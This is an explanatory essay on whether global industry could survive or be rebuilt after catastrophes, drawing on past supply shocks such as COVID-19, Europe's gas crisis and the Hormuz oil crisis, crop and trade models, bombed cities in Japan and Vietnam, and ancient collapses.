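In 2020, governments closed workplaces and borders to slow the spread of COVID-19, and world output fell by about 3%. Output passed its 2019 level the next year, but some shortages lasted longer. Carmakers, for example, halted assembly lines because they lacked inexpensive computer chips. However, the pandemic left power stations, refineries and ports intact, and enough people kept working to run them.

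Germany suffered a more concentrated loss in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports, but that year it stopped sending gas through the Nord Stream pipeline. The Russian cuts reduced Europe's gas supply by the equivalent of 61.9 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas, according to figures from the consultancy Rystad Energy in Finansavisen's *Rystad Energy* (2025). Prices rose above $70 per million British thermal units, several times their usual level. German households and factories used less gas, importers found other suppliers, and the country opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December 2022. Energy-intensive companies such as chemical makers cut production, but the German economy grew slightly in 2022 and shrank slightly in 2023.

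Germany could adapt partly because other countries still had gas to sell. Some of the cargoes that went to Europe would otherwise have gone to poorer countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, which could not match European prices. If every country lost its supply at once, none could buy a replacement from another.

The Hormuz crisis comes closer to that situation. Attacks on ships and soaring insurance costs left many shipowners unable or unwilling to use the strait. In March 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that oil flows through it had fallen from about 20 million barrels a day to a trickle (Schuler 2026, *IEA Warns*). Gulf producers closed wells because they had nowhere to store the oil. Attacks, safety concerns and full storage tanks also shut down more than 3 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the region.

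Schuler (2026), in *IEA Warns Hormuz Crisis Could Trigger First Global Oil Demand Contraction*, reports that by April world oil supply had fallen by 12.8 million barrels a day since February, or about 12%. Yet in May the IEA expected oil demand in 2026 to be only 0.4% lower than in 2025. Before the war, the world had been producing more oil than it needed, which left some slack. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent some of their exports to terminals outside the Strait of Hormuz, and countries including the United States, Brazil and Canada exported more. Governments also agreed to release 400 million barrels from emergency reserves, the largest coordinated release ever. Oil still became expensive, with a benchmark price for North Sea crude averaging $120 a barrel in April and reaching $144 at one point.

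These measures did not end the shortage. In August, 7.6 million barrels a day passed through the strait, 13.1 million fewer than before the war, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026). By November diesel cost more than $200 a barrel, and the IEA projected that the world would spend $1.6 trillion on imported oil and gas in 2026, a quarter more than the year before. The 2.8 billion barrels lost by then equalled about a third of the oil stored worldwide in March. Other producers and lower demand had made up part of that loss, but the IEA warned that consumers were increasingly bearing the shock through high prices as other buffers ran down, according to Daily Sabah's *Strait of Hormuz crisis 'largest threat' to energy security ever*.

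The crisis also showed that a shortage can last for months even when major powers share a strong interest in ending it. In June 2025, Rystad's head of shipping told Finansavisen that the strait mattered too much to both the West and China to stay closed for long, and that someone would eventually force it open. The United States tried to escort ships through, but traffic was still severely disrupted nearly nine months after the war began.

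Some of the effects may be permanent. In an IEA scenario in which shipping through the strait stays risky for years, new pipelines, other suppliers and lower demand cut the oil that has to pass through it from 20 million barrels a day to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035. Anews reports that Fatih Birol, the agency's director, sees no credible way for the energy world to return to its old form. Countries would still have their industry after such a change, but they would have reorganised it.

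COVID-19, the gas crisis and the Hormuz crisis are good evidence that economies can survive the loss of a tenth or more of an important supply, at least for months. They are weaker evidence that economies could survive a worldwide loss of capacity, because each time most of the machinery survived and people still knew how to use it.

### Farming without industry

Researchers have to model the loss of industry because it has never happened on a global scale. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much maize, rice, soybean and wheat farmers could grow if electric grids failed around the world and most industry stopped. Several of the researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

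Moersdorf and colleagues collected data from around 2010 on crop yields in small areas worldwide, along with each area's climate, soil, irrigation, machinery, and use of nitrogen and pesticides. They fitted a statistical model to 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The model in effect compares places that use many industrial inputs with otherwise similar places that use few. They then reduced the industrial inputs in the model to what would be available after the catastrophe.

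In the first year, farmers would rely partly on stocks. The world stores diesel equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and agriculture uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Tractors could run for about 16 months if they got all the diesel, which would leave petrol for essential transport. Fertiliser would run short much sooner. The nitrogen left over from normal production is only about 12% of what farmers use in a year, and Moersdorf and colleagues assumed a similar share for pesticides. Irrigation that relies on powered pumps would stop immediately.

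From the second year, farmers have no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs, one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only added source of nitrogen.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybean yields hold up relatively well at first because the plants take nitrogen from the air, but they fall sharply once the tractors stop. The regions farmed most intensively today lose the most. In parts of Central Europe, yields fall by up to 75%. In Africa, where many farmers use few industrial inputs, the average fall over both periods is about 26%.

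These losses would threaten billions of people, but farmers would still grow more than half as much of each crop as they do now. People could also eat much of the maize and soybeans they now feed to animals. An earlier study based on existing literature estimated that yields would fall by 60%, to pre-industrial levels.

The losses could well be larger than the table shows, as Moersdorf and colleagues acknowledge. They lacked good data on seeds, for example. Most maize farmers plant hybrid seed that specialised companies breed for a single season, and seed saved from the harvest may grow poorly. There may not be enough traditional seed to plant all of today's cropland.

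The comparison between places is also too favourable. A region that lost its tractors last year lacks the trained oxen, suitable tools and skills of a region that has always farmed without them, even if the two look identical in the model. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that farmers could use the first year, while the diesel lasts, to build wagons and tools and learn older methods. Whether farmers managed this would depend on how soon they realised that the power was not coming back.

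Other omissions could make the estimates too pessimistic. The model leaves out crop rotation, other ways to control pests and alternative fertilisers, and assumes nobody restores any of the lost industry. Its odd results include a rise of more than 10% in rice yields without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect may come from mismatched data. The pattern of losses across regions is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

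Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that enough transport would continue to deliver the remaining supplies to farms and distribute food. Without food deliveries, a city could starve even if farms grew enough.

### Trade after the harvests fail

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) examines how the same crop losses would affect the food trade. Its model links countries in a network by the amounts of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans they traded in 2022. If a country's yield of a crop falls by 30%, its exports of that crop to every buyer also fall by 30%. Countries in the model can't find new suppliers.

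Jehn and colleagues compared how a loss of industry and a nuclear war would affect food imports. For the loss of industry, they used Moersdorf's estimates for the period after stocks run out. For the nuclear war, they chose one between India and Pakistan that produces 37 Tg of soot, because it reduces the typical country's wheat yields by about as much. Most countries lost 25% to 50% of their food imports in the loss-of-industry scenario, compared with 50% to 100% in the nuclear war scenario.

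The nuclear war damages trade more because cooling is worst at high latitudes, where the United States, Canada and Russia grow much of the wheat that other countries import. Australia would be the only major wheat exporter left. The loss of industry affects countries more evenly, since farmers almost everywhere use some industrial inputs. Rice does comparatively well in both cases because India, the leading exporter, is warm and uses relatively few inputs.

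Jehn and colleagues also tested how many countries the network could lose. It weakened slowly when they removed countries at random, but collapsed after they removed the most active 10% to 20% of exporters. When they combined the loss of industry with 37 Tg of soot, as might happen in a nuclear war that also destroyed power grids, many countries lost 70% to 100% of their imports.

The model assumes that a country's exports fall only in proportion to its harvest. For example, if a country normally harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20, a 30% fall in its harvest leaves it with 70 tonnes. That is less than its own people normally eat, but in the model it still exports 14. A real government would probably ban exports. Jehn and colleagues expect such bans, so they describe their results as the minimum change to expect from lower yields alone, unless people find other foods.

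Their comparison also leaves out ships' need for fuel and ports' need for power, which are much of what makes the loss of industry dangerous. Jehn and colleagues think that with these effects included, the loss of industry could disrupt trade more than the nuclear war. People might fit ships with sails or run engines on gas made from wood, but nobody knows how quickly they could do so.

The two studies are not independent, because Jehn and his co-author David Denkenberger worked on both, and the second uses yield estimates from the first. An error in those estimates would therefore affect both. Both found that food supplies could fall drastically if industry stopped everywhere, but neither gives a reason to expect such a shutdown.

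### Cascades after a limited nuclear war

A nuclear war could interrupt trade far from the fighting while also destroying capacity in the countries under attack. In October 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, published a white paper on this combination, *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*. Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York, wrote the paper, which combines research on systemic risk, cascading disasters, the collapse of civilisations, and the links between climate and conflict.

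Research on nuclear weapons has mostly dealt with blast, heat, radiation and nuclear winter. Ritchie examines how the effects of nuclear war might spread through systems for food, water, energy, trade, finance and government, which people have built more for efficiency than resilience. Ritchie warns that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices, cause water and power systems to collapse and create economic shocks far beyond the places attacked. Governments could be overwhelmed when people most needed them. Ritchie concludes that countries should strengthen their resilience as well as try to prevent nuclear war.

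In an earlier paper in the same series, Stoutland, Jaworek and Williams (2025, *Global Nuclear Effects*) review research on the economic and financial effects of nuclear war. They argue that decades of globalisation and financial integration make it urgent to reassess what such a war would cost.

The Hormuz crisis makes parts of Ritchie's account more believable. Although the strait was still navigable, many ships stayed away because their owners feared attack or could not afford insurance. After a nuclear attack, owners and insurers might withdraw from a much larger area. A war between India and Pakistan could also stop exports from India, the largest rice exporter.

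But the same crisis is evidence that one severe shock doesn't always bring down everything connected to it. Oil supply fell by about 12%, and the world responded by drawing on reserves, using new routes and consuming less. A limited nuclear war would cause more strain because it would disrupt food, finance and transport together, and might cause panic. It would still leave most of the world's factories, grids and skilled workers unharmed. It could plausibly cause a global catastrophe through hunger, but it would be much less likely to end industry worldwide.

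### What could stop industry everywhere

Outside help can shorten a disaster from decades to a few years. Suppose a catastrophe destroys 1,000 large transformers, and the world's factories can make 500 a year. Replacing them all would take two years. If the catastrophe also cuts off power to nine tenths of those factories, and production falls in proportion, it would take 20 years. A disaster would therefore cause a lasting loss of industry only if it disabled most of the places that could repair the others.

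One large region might be enough to rebuild industry from. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), a study of how the United States could feed itself without crops or foreign trade, suggests that the country's diverse industry might let it maintain most production without imports. But the study assumes that the catastrophe harms only agriculture, so it doesn't test whether American industry could survive both a damaged grid and the loss of trade.

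Moersdorf and colleagues name four possible causes of a worldwide failure: cyber-attacks, solar storms, extreme pandemics, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

Cyber-attacks on power grids have so far been fairly limited. To stop industry everywhere, attackers would have to break into many different systems at about the same time. They would also have to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, since engineers could otherwise restore software and restart the machines. More capable attackers might manage this, but it would be a far larger task than causing even a national blackout.

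A solar storm can send damaging currents through power lines and ruin large transformers, which could leave some places without power for years. Storms tend to affect only particular regions unless they are extremely strong. The largest require an enormous sunspot, which astronomers would probably notice early enough for operators to protect their grids. We lack evidence on how many transformers an extreme storm would destroy and how many usable spares each region has, so it is hard to tell whether the result would be a very expensive disaster or a collapse.

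A pandemic could spread worldwide without an attacker coordinating it. Grid operators might die or be too afraid to go to work, and grids would then fail without maintenance. Moersdorf and colleagues think the disease would have to be considerably deadlier than COVID-19 to cause this. If most workers stayed away out of fear, they could return later and repair the damage, as long as food and water lasted. If a large share of them died, the survivors might lack people with the necessary skills. We can't learn from COVID-19 how few people could keep a grid running, because most essential workers kept going to work.

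A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics across an area as large as the contiguous United States. The harm would fall mainly on the warring countries and their neighbours, so it would take many such explosions to stop industry worldwide. But in a war between major powers, those countries could also lose cities, factories and harvests, and they make much of the equipment that others would need for repairs.

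Such a war is probably the most plausible cause of a lasting loss of industry across most of the world, because it could destroy machinery, kill skilled workers and ruin harvests all at once. An extremely deadly pandemic is the next most plausible cause. Solar storms and cyber-attacks seem more likely to cause regional disasters that other countries could help repair. These judgements rest on reasoning about mechanisms because, as Jehn and colleagues point out, researchers know little about how failures would spread after any of these events.

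Even a war between major powers might spare the grids and factories of Australia, Brazil and Argentina. These countries would then have to keep their industry running without the machine parts, chips and chemicals they import from the northern hemisphere. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how long they could.

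## Could the survivors of a collapse rebuild an industrial society?

If industry also failed in Australia, Brazil and Argentina, survivors would have to rebuild it without help from any country that still had it. The task would be similar after a nuclear war or a supply-chain collapse, although a war would leave fewer people, less equipment and a colder climate. Whatever the survivors' values and institutions, recovery would require at least six things: enough people in groups large enough to last, food grown without industrial inputs, skills and written records, energy, metals, and no second disaster before rebuilding was complete.

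Modest doubts about each condition can add up to serious doubt about recovery. If each of the six had an independent 90% chance of holding, all six would hold only 53% of the time. But survivors could try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. Repeated attempts would help less against obstacles that everyone would face every time, like a lack of coal, than against local and temporary ones, like a bad harvest.

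Few people have studied the question. No university has a department for it, and governments have little incentive to plan for a future in which their country probably no longer exists, according to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

### Enough people to avoid extinction

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to human extinction, within about a generation. She defined a collapse as a period of more than six months in which nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government produce little or nothing. She considered three catastrophes in a world of eight billion people.

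| Example | Immediate deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

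Rodriguez doubts that the pandemic would cause a worldwide collapse. One reader of her essay called the idea nonsensical, arguing that half the population would need only half the food and that the survivors could keep the best half of the farmland and oil wells.

In the other two cases she expects many more deaths after the initial catastrophe, as people run out of supplies and fight over what is left. After the nuclear war, between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive the famine and violence. After the war with biological weapons, natural shocks might cut the population to tens of thousands. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. For comparison, about a billion people would still be alive two years after the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled.

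Rodriguez's conclusion depends on how few people a lasting population needs. She puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, because a smaller group may lack the genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, though it could still last. As an example of growth from a small group, she cites today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases.

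Survivors might also be too scattered to form such groups. If 800,000 people lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks some would very likely meet within a generation, especially near rivers, roads and abandoned cities. Her calculation ignores mountains and oceans and assumes the bands want to meet. Fear of infection or attack could keep them apart for years, but she doubts thousands of bands would all stay apart for a generation.

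She also calculated how vulnerable the groups would have to be for everyone to die. If *n* groups each have a chance *q* of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all die out is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula to 800,000 survivors.

| Number of groups | People in each | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
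| 80 | 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 | 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 | 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 90% the highest plausible chance that a group of 10,000 survivors would die out, and 80% the highest for a group of 100,000. If there were only eight groups, each with an 80% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would still be 17%, so the result is reassuring mainly if survivors live in many separate places.

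The formula also underestimates the chance of extinction if the groups share a danger, as Rodriguez acknowledges. If there is a 5% chance that a persistent pathogen or years of cold would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. She replies that catastrophes affect regions unevenly, and that survivors who rarely travel would rarely pass on a disease.

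Radioactive fallout, for example, would probably spread unevenly. A 1983 study estimated that a 10,000-megaton nuclear war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the figure down to at most 7.5%. Some of the world's roughly 440 civilian power reactors might also melt down if their cooling failed, but Australia, for instance, has only one reactor of any kind.

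Rodriguez calls her work a first step and says she spent from under an hour to ten hours on each part. Her estimates of food stocks are very rough, but her main conclusion doesn't depend on precise ones, because humanity would survive if a few hundred people in one favourable place fed themselves and had children.

### Food, workers and skills

An industrial society needs a large population, though nobody knows the minimum. Great Britain had about seven million inhabitants in the mid-18th century, at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and it could also buy timber, iron and cotton abroad. If the minimum were eight million, a population of 800,000 growing by 1% a year would reach it in about 230 years. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the average for farming societies before 1700, it would take about 2,300 years.

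A less deadly collapse would leave enough people to rebuild, but most of them might have to farm. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) reports that about 80% of Japan's population were farmers in 1798. By 1998 the share was 5%. At the 1798 share, only one person in five would be free to dig ore, build machines, teach or govern. Without industrial inputs, harvests might still be more than half of today's, as Moersdorf and colleagues estimated, but they would take far more labour.

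Survivors would have some time to learn, because they could live on what the old society had left, including food in warehouses, clothes, medicines, tools and fuel. Rodriguez calls this time the "grace period". She estimates that the supplies would last billions of people only several months to a year, but that hundreds of millions might live on them for up to a decade. If only 800,000 people survived, the supplies would decay before people used them up. Petrol goes off after about five years and diesel after about ten. These estimates assume that people eat perishable food first and waste little.

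Some groups of capable people have starved in places where others lived well. Rodriguez recounts how more than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died slowly in the Arctic, where local Inuit knew how to find seals by their breathing holes and which old sea ice was fresh enough to drink. Explorers on the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia died in a region where Aboriginal people had long known how to prepare nardoo, a plant that slowly deprives the body of vitamin B1 if it is prepared badly.

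But many survivors would already have the skills they needed. Rodriguez estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of them to keep the land and tools they need to feed themselves. Others could learn from books. She checked a popular survival handbook for the techniques that would have saved the explorers and found almost all of them, or close substitutes. She recognises, though, that using a technique in winter is harder than finding it in a book.

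This evidence concerns survival, and industrial skills are harder to replace. A subsistence farmer knows how to grow food but probably not how to build a blast furnace, and few engineers could make their own tools from raw materials. Rodriguez quotes Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation, on prisoners of war who built radio receivers from razor blades, pencil graphite and foil. The earphone was harder to improvise, so they often had to salvage one from a wrecked vehicle. Survivors could do a lot with leftover parts long before they could manufacture new ones. If the parts wore out before then, the survivors' grandchildren would have to work from books about machines they had never seen running.

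### The dispute over fuel and metals

In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania 21 metres down. Oil companies now often drill several kilometres down, with machinery that only an industrial economy can make. Arepo's essay *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (2025) compares an industrial society to people who live off a very tall apple tree. They pick the lowest apples first and build longer ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders, their descendants must start again with short ones, which reach only the branches that have already been picked.

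The philosopher William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to recovery from collapse. In a note that Arepo quotes, he puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with current natural resources, but below 90% if people have used up the easily accessible fossil fuels, which would more than double the chance of failure. These are his personal degrees of belief, and there is no record of past recoveries from which to calculate them.

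Coal was more important than oil in the first industrial revolution. It powered pumps and engines, heated kilns and, as coke, helped turn ore into iron. The world has about a trillion tonnes of proved coal reserves, more than a century's supply at the current rate of use, and some of it lies in open pits. Survivors of a collapse in the near future could probably dig coal with fairly simple tools, at least in some places, but much less might be within reach after a collapse a century from now.

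People smelted iron with charcoal for thousands of years, and Brazil still does so on an industrial scale. The main limit is land. If a tonne of iron takes a tonne of charcoal, and a hectare of managed woodland yields a tonne of charcoal a year, then a hundred million people who each used 100 kilograms of iron a year would need ten million hectares, about the area of South Korea. The world now makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year, and making that much with charcoal would take about half of the world's forest. On these round numbers, wood could supply a small industrial society but hardly one as large as today's.

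Water and wind could also provide power. Rodriguez mentions that a robust plant such as the Hoover Dam might in theory keep generating for several years without staff, though many grids would fail within a day. Survivors could also build simple turbines from wood, iron and copper wire. Existing solar panels might work for decades, but making new ones takes extremely pure silicon and much of the industry that survivors would be trying to restore.

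Metals remain after people have used them. Arepo reports that Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have informally suggested that a later civilisation might have it at least as easy as ours did, because so much material would be lying around. Steel beams don't need smelting, and copper wire is almost pure, whereas many mines now work ore that contains less than 1% copper.

Arepo replies that this windfall is smaller than it looks, because scrap lies scattered over huge areas, while a mine concentrates ore in one place that a single road or railway can serve. Metals also corrode, and Arepo suggests that much of the metal ever refined could become thinly spread particles within about 500 years, though reliable corrosion rates are hard to find. But the passage cited for that figure, from Alan Weisman's book *The World Without Us*, describes aluminium parts and stainless steel pans still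 lying in the forest after five centuries.

Recycling also loses metal. If people recycle it once a decade and lose 5% each time, about half the original metal remains after 130 years and about a tenth after 450. Some of the lost metal would be in slag, which people could process again, though this would take more energy. And a society that had been melting steel for more than a century would already have industry, so it could mine poorer or deeper ores.

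Recycling losses are therefore a weak reason to expect a first recovery to fail. They matter more to Arepo's wider argument, which uses a numerical model where each collapse makes rebuilding harder and leaves the next civilisation exposed to its own weapons for longer.

The time between collapse and rebuilding seems to matter more than how much scrap is left. People who restarted industry within a few decades would still have usable steel, dams and roads, and could learn from elderly engineers. If rebuilding took 2,300 years, most of that would be gone, although coal and ore would still be in the ground. A shortage of easily extracted fuel seems more likely to slow recovery than to prevent it, but this is a judgement about possible substitutes. The only industrial revolution with no earlier one to copy relied heavily on coal, so nobody has seen such a revolution succeed without coal.

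### A second disaster

A long recovery also gives other disasters more time to happen. If a disaster severe enough to stop rebuilding had a 1% chance of striking each century, the chance of one striking would be about 3% over three centuries and about 21% over 23 centuries.

Natural disasters alone seem unlikely to wipe out a widely scattered population. Rodriguez notes that in 1931, the deadliest year for natural disasters in the past century, they killed more than 3.5 million people, or just under 0.2% of humanity. A drought or hurricane could easily destroy one settlement, which would be a greater loss for a small population, but settlements on other continents would probably escape it. Survivors concentrated in a single region, such as part of Australia, would lack that protection.

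Violence is harder to predict. Sociologists have found that people usually cooperate after disasters, but survivors of a global collapse, unlike the people they studied, could not expect help to arrive. Rodriguez expects survivors to fight over supplies until the population is small enough to live on what remains. She thinks the fighting would then mostly subside because it would be more dangerous than sharing.

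Survivors might also still have weapons of mass destruction. If countries at war held back half their warheads, as the National Academies committee assumed, thousands could remain after the governments that built them had collapsed. Rodriguez doubts that people who could barely feed themselves would manage to use such weapons, or could reach scattered survivors everywhere with them. But she doesn't consider a second catastrophe later, when a recovering society might be able to use old weapons or build new ones.

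### Bombed cities in Japan

Several studies have measured how places fare in the decades after they are destroyed. Davis and Weinstein examined 303 Japanese cities to find out whether a heavily bombed city would permanently lose its place among the others. American bombers had nearly levelled some of these cities in the Second World War and left others, such as Kyoto, almost untouched.

They compared each city's population growth from 1940 to 1947 with its growth from 1947 to 1960. To isolate the effect of the bombing from earlier trends, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per head to predict each city's wartime growth. They then estimated how strongly this predicted growth was related to growth after 1947. A coefficient of 0 would mean that cities recovered none of their losses relative to other cities, and −1 that they recovered all of them.

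The estimate was −1.05, so the typical city had fully recovered its relative size by 1960. After accounting for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein found that cities had recovered about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965. Government reconstruction money explained little of the recovery. The populations of Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew by between 55% and 96% from 1947 to 1960, and reconstruction money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth in each city.

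In most bombed cities only about 1% of residents had died, and many of the others simply returned home. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are therefore a better test of recovery. The atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, according to data that understate the deaths. Both cities still returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

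Davis and Weinstein's follow-up study, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. A typical city regained its share of the country's population and manufacturing, and even its particular mix of industries. Destroying buildings and machines evidently didn't erase the advantages, such as a harbour or a plain, that had drawn people and companies to a place.

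Both studies measured the size of cities relative to each other. If the war had permanently halved the population of every Japanese city, each would have kept the same share of the total, and this method would have shown no loss. The studies therefore provide good evidence that a country with a functioning economy can refill its ruined cities, but little evidence about how a ruined country recovers.

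### Bombed districts in Vietnam

Vietnam is a harder test because it was much poorer. The United States dropped at least three times as many tons of bombs on Indochina as it did in all of the Second World War, and Vietnam was among the world's 15 poorest countries when the fighting ended. If destruction can trap a place in poverty by leaving people too poor to save and invest, we would expect that to have happened in Vietnam.

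In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 Vietnamese districts. The most heavily bombed tenth had received about 70% of the bombs and other munitions. In Quang Tri province, only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. A simple comparison could mislead, because the bombers may have targeted districts that were already poor. Miguel and Roland therefore used each district's distance from the 17th parallel, the border between North and South Vietnam, to predict how heavily it was bombed. American and Soviet negotiators had settled on that line in 1954 for reasons unrelated to the economies of nearby districts.

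"The Long-Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam" found no lasting increase in local poverty from the bombing. Compared with no bombing, average bombing raised a district's estimated 1999 poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.9 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The national average was 41%. More heavily bombed provinces appeared somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster, and by 1999 they had at least as much access to electricity as other places. There were some signs that damage lasted longer where the bombing was most extreme, as in Quang Tri.

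Those exact figures are no longer reliable. *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"* reports that the original study used the wrong map projection when converting the locations of districts and provinces, which affected the distance measure central to its method. The corrigendum provides corrected tables.

Miguel and Roland also stress that comparing districts cannot show how much the war harmed Vietnam as a whole. In 2005 income per head was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia. The war may explain part of the gap, but the three countries also had very different institutions and policies.

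### Slower recoveries after ancient collapses

The end of the Late Bronze Age shows how long a loss of technology can last. Around 1200 BCE, the Hittite Empire fell and fires destroyed palaces across Greece. The Greek palaces kept their accounts in a script that only a few scribes used, and the script disappeared with the palaces. Greeks did not write again for about four centuries, until they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the eastern Mediterranean.

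Infrastructure that survives a collapse might not make recovery easy, because people can live among the remains of a technology for centuries without being able to reproduce it. This happened in Britain after Roman rule ended around 410 CE. Within a few decades people had largely stopped using coins, the large potteries had closed and the towns had emptied. Roman walls and roads still stood, but most builders no longer worked in mortared stone. In the 670s, the abbot Benedict Biscop had to send to Gaul for masons and glassmakers to build a church in northern England.

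In some ways, the comparison understates modern survivors' chances of rebuilding. They would have millions of printed books, and far more people could read. They would also know that electricity, vaccines and engines are possible, which would spare them many false starts. But a factory that depends on hundreds of suppliers is much harder to re-create than a potter's workshop.

### From local recovery to global recovery

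All these places recovered while other societies still had what these places had lost. Japan received American food aid after 1945 and could import oil, raw materials and machinery. In Vietnam, Miguel and Roland found evidence that extra state investment helped the bombed regions in the early 1980s, and foreign donors also contributed later. Greece got its alphabet from Phoenicia, and Britain brought in masons from Gaul. After a global loss of industry, there would be no outside supplier.

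Humanity's record may also make it look more resilient than it is. If a hundred planets each suffered one global collapse and industrial society returned on only half of them, historians in the new industrial societies would all find that their own civilisation had always recovered. The failures would be visible only on the other fifty planets, where there might be only farmers or nobody at all. Likewise, anyone who examines humanity's past will find that it has avoided extinction so far, whether the odds were good or bad.

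This problem is smaller for local collapses, because outsiders can record a society that never recovers. Rodriguez notes that many societies collapsed for good while humanity as a whole carried on, partly because its groups were so varied and widely spread. This is evidence that humanity can survive in many separate places, but much weaker evidence that it could rebuild industry, because nobody has ever had to do so after losing it everywhere.

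There is therefore good evidence that some people would survive the nuclear wars and supply failures that researchers have modelled. They would only need to farm, fish or forage somewhere, as people did for thousands of years without industry. Estimates of whether survivors would rebuild industry differ far more. MacAskill puts the chance of recovery at 95% or more with present resources, while a rough sketch by Baum and colleagues treats the return of industry as about as likely as its permanent loss. There is too little evidence to tell which estimate is closer, or whether rebuilding would take decades or millennia.

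## Could a society rebuild and still have lastingly different values and institutions?

In the 1970s, East and West Germany both made steel, built cars and ran national power grids, but only West Germans could vote their government out of office. Industrial technology is compatible with very different ways of life. The survivors of a collapse might therefore rebuild industry within a few centuries and still have a society that differs from today's in lasting ways. It might practise slavery or forbid anyone to criticise its rulers, or it might be better than today's.

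### Why the old path might not return

Some people who care most about the distant future think that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with much the same prospects as before. Nick Beckstead disputed this in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). Beckstead, who worked on catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy Project, guessed that civilisation would probably recover fully even if hundreds of millions of people died, but he saw little reason to be confident of it.

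His argument starts from the premise that progress is recent. Average incomes began to rise steeply only with the Industrial Revolution. Widespread democracy, the abolition of slavery, religious tolerance and greater equality for women also came in the last few centuries.

Scholars disagree about what caused this progress. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some form of industrialisation was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge down the generations. In his view, four parts of the world that had little contact with each other developed along similar lines, though at different speeds. The economic historian Joel Mokyr thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture, which arose in Europe and encouraged people to experiment and question authority. Without it, he argued, nobody would have developed antibiotics or computers.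 Even if Christian is right, his claim covers developments like the use of fossil fuels, which a society can adopt without holding elections.

There is also almost no precedent for a catastrophe of this size. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed 3% to 5% of the world's population, and each world war killed 4% or less. The Black Death, which reached Europe in 1347, killed between 17% and 45%, but rapid progress had not yet begun, so the plague could not have interrupted it. Beckstead compares humanity to someone who is looking after a sapling but knows very little about trees. The sapling might survive losing 40% of its branches, but its owner could not be sure it would still grow into a great redwood.

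This ignorance leaves the direction of change uncertain, since a shock might remove an obstacle to progress as well as a support for it. It gives reason to expect decline only if present institutions are unusually good. Suppose they are better than 90% of those that history could have produced. If survivors of a catastrophe drew new institutions at random from those possibilities, there would be a 90% chance that the new ones were worse. If there were instead a 50% chance that survivors kept the old institutions, the chance of decline would fall to 45% and the chance of improvement to 5%. The chance of decline therefore depends heavily on how much survivors would keep.

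### How a setback could become permanent

Beckstead also describes specific ways a catastrophe could do lasting harm. He supposes that science needs enough experienced researchers, talented students who learn from them in person, inventors who turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support the work. Fairly few places have all of these. A catastrophe that hit those places hardest could stall science for decades, even if people elsewhere kept using existing technology.

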